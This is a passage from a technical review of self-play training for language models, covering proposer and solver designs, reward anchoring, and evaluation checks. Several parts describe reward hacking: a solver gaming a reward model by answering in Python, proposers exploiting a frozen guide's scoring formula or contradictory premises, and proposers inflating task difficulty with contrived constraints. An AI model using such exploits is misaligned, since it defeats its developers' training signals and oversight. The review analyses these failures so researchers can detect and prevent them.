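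The estimated long-run solve rate was slightly lower without the guide (65.5%) than with it (67.1%). When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, the estimate varied by about 1.1 points, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The 1.6-point gap is only a little larger. If both estimates are equally uncertain, the standard error of their difference is also about 1.6 points, without counting variation between repeat runs. Better evidence for the guide is that the version with it was ahead throughout training.

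The researchers also tested a proposer that never trained and one that saw no target theorems:

| Version | Proposer sees an unproved target | Guide | Proposer trains | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most |
| Without the guide | Yes | No | Yes | Slightly fewer |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Fewer again, but more than plain reinforcement learning |
| Without targets | No | No | Yes | No more than plain reinforcement learning |

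Showing the proposer the solver's target theorems mattered more than the guide. A trained proposer without targets wrote many difficult theorems, but they didn't help the solver improve. A frozen proposer with targets did better, and it can't learn to game a reward because it isn't trained. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also uses a fixed proposer. But the solver soon masters the kinds of theorem that a fixed proposer writes. The supply of useful tasks then shrinks, and training becomes ordinary practice on the targets.

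The full method's theorems seem to have led towards their targets. For the last 300 targets that the solver proved, the new theorems written for a target were more often suitable for training as the time of its proof approached. This fits the idea that the theorems acted as stepping stones, but the same pattern would appear if the solver and proposer were improving at everything over time.

### When the solver leaves the proposer without a reward

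A proposer can also stop learning because of a fault in the solver. Suppose the solver has two approaches to a theorem, only one of which works, and picks that one 30% of the time. About 94% of groups of eight attempts will then contain both successes and failures. If training makes the solver choose the wrong approach 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups will. A solver this close to deterministic gives most theorems a solve rate of 0 or 1, so the proposer gets no reward for them, however good they are.

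The proposer built by Bailey and colleagues lost its training signal this way in the case described earlier. They trained the solver with CISPO, a group-based method related to GRPO, and the solver's entropy fell rapidly. The estimated long-run solve rate was essentially the same as for CISPO with no proposer.

Their main experiments instead reinforced correct proofs only on theorems with a solve rate of at most one half, so the solver did not keep practising theorems it already found easy. When the solver trained on the targets alone, this method slowed the loss of entropy, and entropy stayed stable once a proposer supplied new theorems. The new theorems seem to keep the solver's attempts varied, which gives the proposer a reward to learn from. The researchers suggest that group-based methods could also work with an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

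Changing the proposer's reward would not fix this kind of failure. If that reward falls, the designer should first check whether the solver's attempts at the same task still differ.

### Other ways to anchor the proposer

Self-Guided Self-Play ties its proposer to real targets both through its instructions and through its reward. Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, use only the instructions. Their "goalposts" are 146 competition programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter model failed in 100 attempts out of 100, even after several kinds of training. The method has two steps:

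1. The proposer sees a goalpost and writes an easier version. The system accepts it if the solve rate is between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. The proposer sees only this easier version and writes a harder one, with a solve rate between 0.1 and 0.5. Hiding the goalpost discourages it from copying superficial features.

The solver trains on both tasks. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, so the proposer gets no extra reward for staying close to the goalpost.

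GASP solved 33.7% of 216 new problems at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero, which has no goalposts. That is a difference of five or six problems between three GASP runs and a single published model, and both teams had chosen their best checkpoints using tests that included this one. GASP also solved 11 of the 146 goalposts across its three runs, whereas reinforcement learning on the goalposts alone solved none. However, a model that solved a goalpost at one point in training could fail to solve it at the next. A variant that asked directly for a hard task, without an easier one first, had almost the same test score, 33.4%, but solved only two goalposts.

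Jana and colleagues did not check whether the intermediate tasks led towards the goalposts, and found that the proposer often raised difficulty just by adding constraints. One goalpost is to work out how far someone can move through a grid containing magnets. The easier version is to find the largest open area in a maze. The harder version adds diagonal connections, which change the problem, and "additional complex patterns of walls", which don't require a different method. Artificial complexity can therefore come from a model's tendencies as well as from its reward.

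Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried to prevent gaming with a quality score. A single 3-billion-parameter model both wrote instructions and followed them, and a separate reward model scored its responses. In the first version, the proposer was a minimax adversary. A penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged the proposer from writing meaningless text, but some runs still degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". In their example, the solver learned to game the reward model by answering most requests in Python, which scored highly.

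The second version adds a score from 0 to 7, which the original model gives to each instruction-response pair. Two points are for a clear instruction and five are for a good response. Both the proposer and the solver receive this score, so the proposer is also rewarded for instructions that the solver can follow well. This partly cancels the proposer's incentive to make the solver fail.

The researchers report that training could continue more or less indefinitely with this quality score. For a model already trained on an existing set of instructions, the win rate against the original model rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it. When training started from the original model, the score made almost no difference, with win rates of 40.6% and 40.1%. The sample instructions also became more contrived. After 500 rounds, one asked how Montessori and traditional classrooms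 differ, and after 1,500, another asked for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, with a working compiler, in under 1,000 characters.

The quality score is added to the rest of the reward, so difficulty can make up for low quality. Multiplying the scores, as Self-Guided Self-Play does, is stricter because a zero for quality makes the whole reward zero. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) also multiplies scores, for validity, correctness and structure. Its target for structure changes with the solver's ability, so the proposer can't increase its reward just by making problems larger.

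In SPICE, the model acts as proposer by reading a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writing a question with an answer taken from the text. It then has to answer the question without seeing the passage. The answer keys are more reliable because they come from the text instead of the model's memory. Performance was 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. The choice of reward mattered about as much. With the same documents, Absolute Zero's reward gave 40.7%, R-Zero's gave 43.6%, and a bell curve centred on a solve rate of one half gave 44.9%.

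Giving the proposer documents doesn't stop it from writing questions that nobody could answer without reading those documents. If a multiple-choice question with four options asks for an arbitrary detail, a solver that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, the SPICE reward for this question averages about 0.68 out of 1, even though practicing on it teaches the solver nothing general. Liu and colleagues found that a fixed solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% on questions from later versions of the proposer. They attribute the drop to questions that need more reasoning, and their examples support this explanation, but unanswerable questions would also lower the success rate.

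One way to exclude unanswerable questions is to check that the solver can answer them when given the source material. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to find information, rewards the proposer when the solver fails, but also requires the solver to answer correctly when given the material the proposer retrieved. The paper warns that reward hacking could make the training ineffective without this condition. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) instead builds questions from a network of linked facts. Its questions grew steadily harder, and the share of valid ones rose.

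The results below use different tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable:

| System | Anchor | Effect on the proposer's reward | Result with anchor | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Guide's score for relevance and clarity | Multiplies the difficulty score | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| GASP | Hard real problems in the instructions | None | 33.7% | 31.2% |
| Language Self-Play, after earlier training | Quality score from the original model | Added to the difficulty score | 43.1% | 40.0% |
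| SPICE | Documents that supply questions and answers | Supplies the answer key used to measure difficulty | 43.9% | 40.7% |

### Whether the guide can be gamed

A guide's score is part of the proposer's reward, so the proposer can learn to exploit the guide's mistakes. Zhou's experiments on self-judging showed that a judge's approval can drift far from real accuracy when training rewards that approval. The guide in Self-Guided Self-Play has two advantages over such a judge. Lean checks every proof, so the guide never decides whether the solver was right, and a high guide score earns the proposer no reward unless the solver also proves the theorem.

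However, the guide is frozen while the proposer keeps learning. The proposer wrote a theorem for every unproved target in every round, and about a third of the targets were still unproved at the end, so it had more than 200,000 chances to find a weakness in the guide. The guide's average score was high throughout, which could mean either that the theorems remained good or that the proposer had learned to exploit the guide. The normal length and form of the theorems don't distinguish between these explanations, because the guide is instructed to penalise complicated conclusions. The solver's continued progress on the targets is more informative, since the guide has no control over it.

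Bailey and colleagues also wrote the guide's rubric in response to gaming they had already seen. They ran a long trial, read the theorems, identified their flaws and told the guide to mark them down. The final instructions specifically mention conclusions made of many unrelated alternatives. The guide is therefore good at catching that trick, but there is less reason to expect it to catch a new one, and researchers might have to repeat this work for another subject.

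A proposer could exploit the scoring formula, because a hard but irrelevant theorem can earn a higher reward than an ideal stepping stone. An unrelated theorem with a simple conclusion gets a guide score of 4, with one point for relevance, two for simplicity and one for having no unnecessary premises. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 × 4 = 3.5. An ideal stepping stone has the maximum guide score of 8, but if the solver proves it in five of eight attempts, the reward is only 0.375 × 8 = 3.

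Contradictory premises are another possible loophole, because they make any conclusion provable and Lean would accept the proof. The rubric covers unnecessary premises but not contradictory ones, so a theorem with a hidden contradiction and a relevant-looking conclusion might score well. Neither loophole is known to have affected the experiment, but a designer could look for both by sampling high-scoring theorems and checking them separately.

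Other systems use similar judges. In *SAGE* (2026), a critic scores each problem for clarity, relevance and form, and this score counts towards the proposer's reward alongside difficulty. Jana and colleagues recommend trying judges in GASP too, arguing that models can often recognise a good stepping stone more reliably than they write one.

Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen guide won't be good enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a theorem useful will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to give high scores to theorems that were soon followed by a proof of their target. This would tie its judgment to results, although a theorem can come just before a proof without having helped. *J-Zero* (2026) already develops its judge together with the proposer and solver. A changing judge can respond to new tricks, but its scores may not be comparable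 across rounds, so a designer would still need fixed target problems to tell whether the tasks were getting better.

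## Testing whether a self-made curriculum helps

A solver usually improves during self-play, but it might have improved just as much on tasks from an untrained proposer, or on tasks that people had already written. A reviewer can find out by changing the source of the tasks and keeping everything else the same:

| Comparison run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Solver-only baseline, where the proposer gets no training of its own | Whether the proposer's reward adds anything |
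| Frozen proposer, which never changes | Whether the tasks need to change as the solver improves |
| Random tasks that pass the same validity checks | Whether choosing tasks beats drawing them at random |
| Fixed set of human-written tasks | Whether generated tasks are better than existing ones |

A solver-only baseline keeps the proposer frozen if the proposer is a separate model, as in the theorem-proving experiments of *CompassPlay*. When one model both proposes and solves tasks, as in the paper's coding experiments, training it as a solver also changes the tasks it proposes.

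This difference may explain some conflicting results. Absolute Zero kept most of its gain without training in the proposer role, and the solver-only run in *CompassPlay* did about as well on mathematics as the older difficulty reward. By contrast, *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reports that freezing the proposer consistently lowered performance across models and benchmarks, and attributes this to the solver outgrowing a fixed proposer. Absolute Zero's proposer could still change along with the solver.

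The same paper includes a control in which a coin toss decides the solver's reward. If the solver still improves, the gain doesn't come from learning correct answers. The solver did far better when rewarded for correct answers than when rewarded at random.

The baselines also need careful tuning. Bailey and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for three kinds of ordinary reinforcement learning and compared self-play with the best of them. Comparing it with the worst would have made self-play look more impressive.

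### Matching the compute

A fair comparison counts the attempts used to score tasks. *Explorer-Zero* makes eight attempts per task just to estimate the solve rate, then makes new attempts to train the solver.

In a *CompassPlay* run with the difficulty reward, scoring tasks took 44% of the time in each training step, and updating the model took 8%. The solver-only run trained no proposer but took nearly as long in total because it also measured solve rates. If its time was divided in the same way, skipping those measurements would allow about 1.8 times as many training steps in the same time. The published comparison therefore probably understates what a designer could achieve without training a proposer.

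*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compares training with and without a curriculum at matched compute, though its curriculum was human-designed, not self-made. A small model learned to reason many steps ahead without writing the steps down. One run gradually increased the number of steps, and the other allowed the maximum from the start. With a maximum of 128 steps or fewer, both runs eventually learned the task, but the curriculum run was 1.25 to 2.27 times as efficient. With 256 steps, the curriculum run reached 98% accuracy while the other levelled off at about 45%. Testing only the shorter tasks would have shown that the curriculum saved compute, but not that it could also raise final accuracy.

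### Running for longer and more than once

Many self-play experiments stop after three to five rounds, which may be too early to see a decline. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. They then tested it on 500 separate mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each:

| Round | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
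|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

A four-round experiment would have shown steady improvement. Stopping training at different times can also make one method's tasks look better than another's. In one system, a rule for stopping early added 2.3 points to the mathematics average, and giving more weight to new material added a further 1.1. Plotting accuracy for every round helps separate these effects.

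When a run is too expensive to continue, a fitted curve can estimate where it would level off. Bailey and colleagues used

share of targets proved = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

where C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the initial share and A is the long-run limit. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway to its limit, and B controls how steeply it rises. The fit stayed stable when they left out the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. However, a target counts as proved for good after one success, so this measure can't fall even if the solver forgets how to prove it. A reviewer also needs the current solver's accuracy.

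Repeated runs show how much of a difference between methods could be chance. Across three *CompassPlay* runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 6.6 points on one mathematics competition test and 2.9 points on the average of five tests. If the standard deviation is 2 points, it takes at least eight runs of each method for a gain of 2 points to be twice its standard error. Reporting the best checkpoint on the test set also biases the result upward, because it picks the highest of many noisy scores. *CompassPlay* avoids this by averaging 11 evaluations from the last quarter of training.

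### Testing on tasks from outside the loop

The solve rate on the proposer's own tasks is a poor measure of progress because it can stay near one half while the solver improves, as the tasks get harder too. The final test should use fixed tasks that neither the proposer nor the solver has used, even as references for a reward. Evaluators should score each skill separately, since an average across skills can hide the collapse of the trained skill, and they should also examine the worst results separately.

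A reviewer can see how the generated tasks change by saving some from each stage and giving them all to the same solver. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, did this with 800 of Absolute Zero's questions about program outputs and found that the later questions were harder. Harder questions are not necessarily more useful. A reviewer could test usefulness directly by training separate fresh copies of one solver on the early and late questions, with the same compute for each.

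### Better odds or new abilities

A higher score on single attempts can mean that the solver has learned to solve new problems, or that it succeeds more reliably on problems it could already solve sometimes. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, helps distinguish the two. Suppose a solver starts with a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt, and after training, it always solves five and never solves the others. Training has raised pass@1 from 10% to 50% but lowered pass@64 from 99.9% to 50%.

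Chae and colleagues tested Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter models against the models they started from, on programming and competition mathematics. The trained models did better with few attempts, while the original models did better with many, though not by a statistically significant margin. This suggests that self-play mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce before training.

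They also found that entropy fell during training, so the models' outputs became less varied. Entropy stayed higher in a 3B run where the model wasn't trained in the proposer role, perhaps because the shared model received fewer updates. They conclude that the proposer is the critical component for improvement, but they measured entropy, not accuracy, for this run. In another run, changing the proposer's reward to favour a solve rate of one half barely affected entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%.

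Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that self-play can't go beyond the original model. The solver trains only on its own attempts, so it never trains on a solution with zero probability. But language models normally give every text a nonzero probability. For very unlikely solutions, the argument only limits how much their probability can grow in one update. If the limit were 10% per update, 200 updates could still multiply the probability by about 190 million. The argument also treats each task separately, whereas a curriculum relies on practice on one task improving performance on another.

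Outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses many attempts to find problems at or beyond a model's limit. A teacher then supplies a few worked solutions to these problems before reinforcement learning continues. The model's results improved with both one attempt and 256 attempts, and fewer problems remained unsolved. This fits Chae and colleagues' view that outside solutions can overcome the limit, but it doesn't show that self-play alone can.

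### When generated theorems can extend a solver's reach

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that self-play can greatly expand what a solver can prove under certain conditions. They treat theorems as points in a network and link pairs on which any solver of the given type has similar success rates. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The system starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows.
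2. After training on enough examples of a collection of theorems with known proofs, the solver proves nearly all of that collection with a success rate of at least p.
3. Success rates on linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The proposer can list every theorem linked to a given one.
5. The network is infinite, and a large enough share of the links from any finite group of theorems leads out of the group.

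In each round, the proposer moves from known theorems to randomly chosen neighbours. The system keeps the neighbours that the solver proves in at least a fraction p/2 of attempts, records their proofs and trains on them. If p is 0.5, the solver proves a neighbour of a mastered theorem at least a quarter of the time, so it finds a proof within eight attempts about 90% of the time.

Let ε be the share of theorems on which training may fail, and let 1/κ be the smallest share of links leading out of any finite group. The guaranteed number of provable theorems grows each round by a factor of

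((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

If at least half the links lead out, κ is 2. With ε = 0.05, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round. Once ε reaches 0.125, growth is no longer guaranteed.

For task F in the running example, the theory suggests that self-play can succeed if a chain of small steps connects F to tasks the solver already knows, but it doesn't show that such a chain exists. Much of the result also depends on assuming that skill carries over to neighbouring theorems and that training then turns occasional success into reliable success (the second and third assumptions). A reviewer can test this by measuring the solve rate on related tasks before and after the solver practises a given one.

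The number of provable theorems can also grow without much variety, for example through ever longer sums. Copies of one theorem may link mostly to each other, which violates the fifth assumption. Chen and Li therefore propose favouring neighbours that lead to different parts of the network. Suppose a network has clusters of 1,000 theorems, and each theorem has one link to each of three other clusters. A random step then leaves the cluster about 0.3% of the time. In the special networks they analyse, their method would raise this to about 75%.

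A real proposer might adapt to the current solver or combine two known theorems into a third, but the theory leaves out both.

### Measuring what the tasks can teach

Test scores may reveal a problem only after several rounds of wasted training. In their March 2026 study, Liu and colleagues instead measure the tasks' epiplexity, or learnable structure, by training a model on them:

epiplexity ≈ sum over all tokens of (bits needed to predict the token when first seen − bits needed after training)

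As with learning progress, text that the model already predicts perfectly adds nothing, and coin tosses add nothing unless the model memorises them. To limit memorisation, the researchers use the point in training where the combined loss from learning the tasks and predicting held-out ones is lowest.

In the first experiment, models of different sizes learned from Absolute Zero's three types of programming task. Stronger proposers produced tasks with more learnable information, and tasks that involved writing a program from examples contained the most. As the solver's size increased, the measured information rose and then fell, a pattern attributed to larger models memorising the data.

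Liu and colleagues then ran self-play for nine rounds with a 3-billion-parameter model. On program-writing tasks, the solver's reward rose from −0.30 to −0.15, while epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure, jumped between about 76,000 and 460,000 bits. They see this as evidence that task quality can be unstable even while rewards rise. But the epiplexity values cluster around two levels, so the jumps may partly come from the estimate using a different point in training each time. Liu and colleagues also caution that the measure is new and that learnable structure isn't always useful.

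To compare successive rounds, Wang and colleagues train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then test how much worse it predicts the next round's. In the 15-round R-Zero experiment, this difference reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. Reward variance, entropy and two measures of word variety did not clearly predict the peak. Across six methods, the difference fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level raised average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3.

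This check adds only about 2% to the compute for an 8B model, but it measures novelty rather than usefulness. If the proposer switched to gibberish, the small model would predict it badly and the score would rise.

### Warning signs

Each sign below can have several causes, so the next check matters more than the sign itself.

| Sign | Likely failure | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward rises but held-out accuracy stays flat | Reward gaming | Read the highest-scoring tasks and train a fresh solver on them |
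| Agreement between answers rises above true accuracy | Shared wrong answers | Check a sample of labels with an independent verifier |
| Few proposed tasks enter training | Invalid tasks or too narrow a difficulty range | Count rejections by reason |
| Tasks keep getting longer | Artificial complexity | Remove the extra conditions and see whether the solution method changes |
| Solve rates pile up at 0 and 1 | Solver's attempts have become too similar, or tasks are too easy or too hard | Measure the variety of attempts at the same task |
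| Each batch looks varied but resembles earlier rounds | Diversity collapse | Compare solution methods across rounds, as Li and colleagues did |
| Solve rate stays near one half despite practice | Randomness or missing information | Reveal the hidden fact and see whether the solver then succeeds |
| Stored tasks have high solve rates and accuracy stops rising | Mastered tasks are using up training time | Retest old tasks regularly, as Yu and colleagues recommend |
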